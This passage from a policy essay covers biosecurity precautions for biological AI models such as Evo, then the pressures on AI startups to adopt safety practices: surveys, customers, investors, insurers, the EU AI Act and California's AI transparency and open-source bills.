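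The precaution was easier to adopt because the first Evo was a model of bacteria and their viruses, so leaving out human viruses took away little that its developers wanted. A lab building a model to design vaccines would give up much more. It also helped that the team included people whose job was to think about misuse and who could raise concerns while the work was under way. According to Arc Institute's *Evo*, Tina Hernandez-Boussard, Madelena Ng and Ashley Lewis of Stanford investigated the ethics and safety of the first model. All three are co-authors of the paper.

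The commitments probably had little to do with the Evo team's choice of data. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, the two senior scientists behind Evo, both signed the statement, but the first Evo preprint came out around the same time, in early 2024, and the team had presumably chosen its data some time before.

Other developers have noticed the example but have not always followed it. The paper on *Protein Set Transformer*, a model trained on viruses, mentions the data left out of Evo and of ESM3, a protein model. Protein Set Transformer's developers judged its risks to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect humans. The example seems to have prompted them to explain their decision, which is more than most developers do. They may well be right about the risks, but they assessed their own model and had an obvious interest in finding the risks low.

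### Openness and uncertain risk

Many of these scientists worry that safety rules will damage open science. Under the 2024 commitments, decisions about release should start from openness, and nobody should exaggerate risks as an excuse to limit it. Openness has helped other researchers use Evo 2, whose developers released the model, code and training data. Within about a year, other groups had used it to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals. Outsiders can also test an open model for dangers that its developers missed.

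The main reply is that developers often choose openness by default, without deliberately weighing these benefits against the risks, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues. Someone can accept the case for openness and still think a lab should spend a few days looking for serious risks before publishing a model it can't take back. Evo 2 also shows that developers can sometimes leave out the most worrying data and publish everything else.

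A second objection is that nobody knows how large the risk is. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of whether AI increases biological risk and found the research still at an early stage. Some of them work at Mistral AI and Cohere, which have a commercial interest in light regulation, but this does not make their reading of the studies wrong. After the toxic-molecule paper, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough such weapons. Turning a list of molecules on a computer into a weapon does take much more work.

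Supporters of compulsory DNA screening acknowledged in an open letter that the evidence on present risks from AI is "genuinely mixed" (GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*). They argued that screening is worthwhile regardless of AI, because scientists and governments had recognised the need for it decades earlier. Given the uncertainty, cheap precautions like screening are preferable to closing off whole classes of model. Testing models is still worthwhile, because the lack of tests is part of why the risk is uncertain. In Epoch's newer collection, only about nine models, excluding the frontier labs' language models, came with a reported test for dangerous abilities.

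### What funders, journals and governments ask for

Funders can reach scientists before a model exists, as Stanford's ethics review does. Funders that sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) pledge to review biosecurity before awarding money and to check afterwards whether researchers followed good practice. Without that later check, a funder has little idea whether researchers kept the promises in their applications. But the compact is voluntary, and each funder writes its own plan for carrying it out.

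Journals can ask for changes before publication, as the editor of the toxic-molecule paper did. The 2024 commitments suggest that journals could also require authors to have used screened DNA. But a journal often acts too late to influence the release of a model. *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper about a year after the team put the model online, and by then people had downloaded it more than 100,000 times. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes evaluating models during an embargo. For a model like Evo 2, the embargo would have to begin before the preprint.

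Governments have paid more attention to DNA orders than to models. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening. It warns that current methods rely heavily on lists of known pathogens and can miss unfamiliar designs. Such rules put most of the work on suppliers, so a university group could comply with all of them and still publish a model without testing it.

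Some scientists want governments to go further. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, argued that governments should evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures if necessary. Hernandez-Boussard, Ng and Lewis, who worked on Evo's safety, co-wrote the paper, so they evidently did not think voluntary precautions were enough. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) propose controlling access to the most sensitive data on pathogens. Developers would then have to justify getting data that careful teams now have to choose to leave out.

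## AI startups: customers, investors and law

The protein designers who signed the 2024 commitments are accountable to hardly anyone for keeping them. A startup has customers, investors and suppliers who can ask for a precaution and withhold business, money or services if they don't get it. Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, says that startups face many of the same ethical problems as large firms without their legal teams, regulatory experience or funding. When a company of eight people spends two weeks on testing, its product is probably two weeks late. If one client provides half the company's revenue, that client may decide whether the testing happens.

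According to *Startups and AI policy*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, startups that train their own model instead of building on someone else's usually aim at a narrow market. UnaliWear, for example, trained a model to tell from a watch's sensors whether the wearer has fallen or just flopped into a chair. UnaliWear can choose its own training data, but a startup that uses another company's model has to accept that company's choices and may need to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

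### Written principles and what they cost

The most detailed survey of startups' precautions is now more than five years old. For *Ethical AI development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) contacted 3,790 AI startups between January and March 2021 and received 225 responses (6%). Their main tables cover 160 startups, of which 93 (58%) had written principles on AI ethics. Thirty-seven of the startups with principles said they had turned down business because of them, 33 had dropped training data and ten had dismissed an employee. More than half had done at least one of these.

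A later version of the survey had 376 responses from 4,593 startups, and 59% of respondents had a written set of principles. About 40% of those with a policy had never given anything up to follow it, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. So roughly 35% of all respondents had given something up to follow their principles. The two samples may overlap, so the later survey doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

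Both surveys probably make startups look more careful than they are. More than nine in ten companies did not respond, and founders who cared about ethics had more reason to respond. In the 2021 survey, Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the startups' age and location but could not adjust for their interest in ethics. They also relied on executives' descriptions of their own companies, and they acknowledge that companies might have taken some of the costly steps without adopting any ethics principles. Most of their questions concerned bias and privacy, so the answers provide little evidence about testing for misuse.

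Newer surveys don't replace the earlier ones. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries, but did not focus on startups.

### Large partners and experience with privacy law

In the 2021 survey, startups that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles than other startups. They were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles, and 15 points more likely to have dropped data.

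Startups with partners were more likely to have turned down business or dropped data over their principles, partly because they were more likely to have principles at all. About 40% of the startups with principles had turned down business, so a 23-point lead in having principles would by itself produce a lead of about 9 points in turning down business (0.23 × 0.40). The remaining 14 points of the lead in turning down business might reflect a greater willingness to act. For dropped data, the same calculation accounts for about 8 of the 15 points.

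Large technology firms may insist that their partners take care because a partner's biased product could embarrass them. They may also choose partners that are already careful, a possibility Bessen and colleagues could not rule out.

Startups with experience of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), were 24 percentage points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped data because of them. But the researchers counted a startup as experienced if it had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply with the GDPR. A single deletion could therefore count both as experience of the law and as data dropped because of the startup's principles. A company that has had to find out what data it holds could still plausibly find the next precaution easier. Being in Europe made little difference by itself, since 58% of European startups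 had principles, compared with 61% in North America.

### What practitioners at small and large firms report

Most research on how companies adopt such precautions concerns larger firms. Winecoff (2022) noted that earlier studies had mostly covered organisations mature enough to be considering specific measures, such as tests for fairness. More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. The review cites only six studies for its finding that startups have even more trouble getting support for such work. In one, people at small businesses recognised the value of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive meant they could do little of it.

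Practitioners in these studies named four ways to persuade managers: making the work easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers or users want it, and citing current or expected regulation. The regulatory argument was most effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments, which few startups have. Customer demand and easier tools may therefore matter more to startups, but this is an inference from how the companies differ, and only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment.

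### Customers' questionnaires and certificates

Deng and colleagues report that some large companies now include criteria for responsible AI in their purchasing decisions. A startup that wants to sell to such a company may have to complete a questionnaire about its data, security and testing. Two studies in the review found that companies gave more support to work on explaining a model's decisions once they could see that customers wanted it. A customer's request is more concrete than a general appeal to reputation because the startup knows which sale depends on it.

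However, a questionnaire can easily lead to compliance only on paper. If a customer asks only whether a startup has an AI policy, the startup can copy another company's. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, takes more work because an auditor has to check how the company reviews AI risks and assigns responsibility for them. But the certificate covers the company's management of AI and does not show that a particular product passed a safety test.

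Deng and colleagues warn that this kind of procedure can replace real change. They cite research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up formal personnel procedures. Courts treated the procedures as evidence of diligence even when the employers' practices had not changed. A customer could reduce this risk by asking for the results of a specific test on the version it is about to buy.

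Better auditing might help customers without technical staff too. In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). If the standards make audit reports more reliable, these customers could rely on a report instead of having to judge a startup's answers themselves.

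### Investors' pledges and funding

In November 2023 dozens of venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments drawn up by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs. Under the commitments, startups should consider the risks of their AI, test their products and be open about how they work. Like the protein designers' statement, the commitments relied on the signatories' goodwill. An investor who wanted to enforce them could make a test result a condition of the next round of funding, because investors, like Stanford's grant-makers, would have the most power just before paying.

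The surveys give mixed evidence on whether investors encourage precautions. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, startups with earlier funding from institutional investors were more likely to have principles, but in the main results they were about 25 percentage points less likely. In a further analysis that combined two measures of funding, startups that had both were more likely to have adopted principles.

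In the later survey, startups with an AI policy did not raise more money than others, while those that had taken practical steps did. A single step made little difference, but the link with funding was significant for startups that had taken three or more. The researchers concluded that investors notice and value such steps.

That is possible, but one of the steps was hiring a woman or a member of an ethnic minority as a programmer, which 62% of the startups had done. Fast-growing startups hire more people of every kind and tend to raise more money, so the link could appear even if investors ignored ethics. To separate the explanations, researchers could show investors otherwise identical company profiles, randomly add evidence of safety testing to half of them, and compare how many in each half led to a meeting.

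### Insurers and model suppliers

An insurer can ask how a startup tests its product before agreeing to cover it, and can charge more or exclude claims involving AI. This gives the startup a reason to test only if it wants insurance or its customers insist on it, and if testing lowers the price or makes cover available. Insurers are well placed to find out whether testing reduces harm, since they could compare the claims of clients who tested with those of clients who did not.

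Suppliers of closed models can act much faster. Their terms forbid certain uses, and they can close a customer's account, as OpenAI, Anthropic and others did to some outside researchers. For a startup whose whole product runs on one company's model, losing that account could be as serious as losing card payments was for Civitai. The threat is weaker for developers who use both open and closed models, as half of those in SlashData's survey did, because they already know how to switch. Strict terms may push some risky products onto open models, where no supplier can cut off access.

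### What the EU AI Act asks of small firms

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to small companies too. Software for ranking job applicants is "high-risk" under the Act, so even a three-person startup that sells it has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The Act exempts many AI systems released under a free licence, but not those that are high-risk, do something the Act bans or fall under its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

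The Act offers small firms help with compliance. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) lists training, contact points for questions, standard templates and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can develop and test products under a regulator's supervision. The European Commission also runs a help desk and an online compliance checker.

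Compliance checkers are tools that list the legal duties that apply to a product, based on a developer's answers to questions about it. They appeal to small companies and individual developers, who often lack the expertise to interpret the law. But *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) warns that an unreliable checker could create substantial risks for privacy and security. The maker of the job-ranking software might wrongly conclude from a faulty checker that it has no legal duties. That would be worse than having no checker if the startup would otherwise have asked a lawyer.

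The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The startup with the job-ranking software therefore gained 16 months, but it will still have to comply. The delay does not cover the transparency rules for chatbots.

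The postponement could increase or reduce precautions. Deng and colleagues found that companies often create policies and assign staff when they expect regulation, even before anyone enforces it. A startup that was preparing for August 2026 might use the extra time to do the work properly, or it might move its engineers back to the product. Some people were already spending little time on such work. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), seven of 15 survey respondents (47%) spent less than ten hours a month checking legal requirements such as those of the AI Act and the GDPR, though the survey was small and did not focus on startups.

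### Frontier laws and California's labelling law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mostly does not apply to startups. According to *California's newly signed AI law* (Edwards, 2025), it requires companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state. Some lighter duties apply to any company that trains a model with enough computing power, but very few startups do. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers of frontier models. Neither law therefore gives an ordinary startup much reason to test its product, although a startup may benefit from what its model supplier has to publish.

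California has instead extended its AI Transparency Act to smaller providers. The Act requires providers to put a hidden, machine-readable label in images, video and audio made by their AI, and to offer a free tool for checking it. At first it covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026 and effective immediately, removed that threshold. The Act now covers anyone who creates a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, including a two-person startup with an image generator.

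The penalties are large for a company of that size. Before SB 1000, the fine was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, according to TechInformed. At that rate, a startup that left out the labels for 30 days could owe $150,000.

Lawmakers also made compliance easier. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) notes that, under the June version of SB 1000, providers could send users to another organisation's checking tool instead of building their own. This is a useful way to adapt a rule to small firms because it removes some of the work while keeping the precaution.

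### Did rules that fit small developers win more support?

Open-source developers have recently lobbied for changes to two California bills, which gives a rough test of whether accommodating them increases support. One bill concerned children's online safety, not AI. A 2025 law, AB 1043, required operating system providers to ask users' ages at account setup and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central accounts. These volunteers warned that they might have to redesign their systems or stop serving Californians.

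Lawmakers responded with a second bill, AB 1856, which exempts anyone who distributes operating systems or applications under licences that let people copy, share and modify them. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, cites this as evidence that developers and lawmakers can find workable rules together. The Assembly passed the bill 68 to 1 after adding an exemption, according to EFF's *CA's AB 1856 Exempts Open Source but Expands Age-Gating*.

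The vote doesn't show that the exemption won over any lawmakers, because the original law had passed without an exemption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, acknowledged that the exemption eased the problem for open-source developers but still opposed the bill, which also extended age checks to browsers and websites. The exemption may also be too broad. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the wording might let Microsoft or Google claim it because they distribute some open-source software.

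More importantly, an exempt project doesn't have to do anything, so developers' support for an exemption is poor evidence that they would support a modest duty.

SB 1000 is a better test because it kept duties for small developers. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the AI company Black Forest Labs objected to a clause that would make developers revoke the licence of anyone who failed to meet certain obligations. Open-source licences are meant to be permanent so that people can safely build on one another's work. The coalition proposed requiring developers only to describe good practice in their documentation, since the law already applied directly to anyone who modified and offered a system.

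Other open-source advocates disagreed. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, published a template letter for developers to send to their state senators. It accused the companies of deliberately misunderstanding open-source licences to oppose the law. The coalition therefore did not represent all open-source developers, and hobbyists may have had different concerns from the companies that host their work.

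By June the bill required developers to respond only to violations by licensees they could identify, and explicitly did not require them to monitor how others used their systems. This is close to Slater's view that developers' duties should depend on what they know and control. No organisation had registered opposition by then, and the Senate had already passed the bill by 33 votes to 1. But the bill also extended the law to thousands of potential small providers, so lawmakers can support a rule almost unanimously even when it adds to small developers' work.

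A third bill, AB 412, fits the idea better. It would require AI developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin (2026) calls this practically impossible in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*. The bill stalled in 2025 and returned in 2026. The difficulty of complying for small developers may have contributed to the delay, but EFF (2025) also objected that copyright is a federal matter and that courts were still deciding whether AI training is fair use. Those objections would apply even if every developer could comply easily.

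Slater also notes that developers need legal and technical expertise to influence a bill. A startup with eight employees usually can't pay for that, so lawmakers may hear about small developers' problems mainly from larger organisations that can, such as GitHub and Mozilla. Surveying small developers before drafting a rule would show more directly what they could do and what it would cost them.

SB 1000 also offers an unusually good chance to measure what small developers do after a rule takes effect. Researchers could generate an image with each of several hundred public systems every month and check for the required label. Systems with more than a million users have had to comply since 2 August 2026 and smaller ones since 30 September, so researchers could compare how quickly each group added labels. They could also record which small systems use a ready-made labelling tool and which block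 visitors from California.
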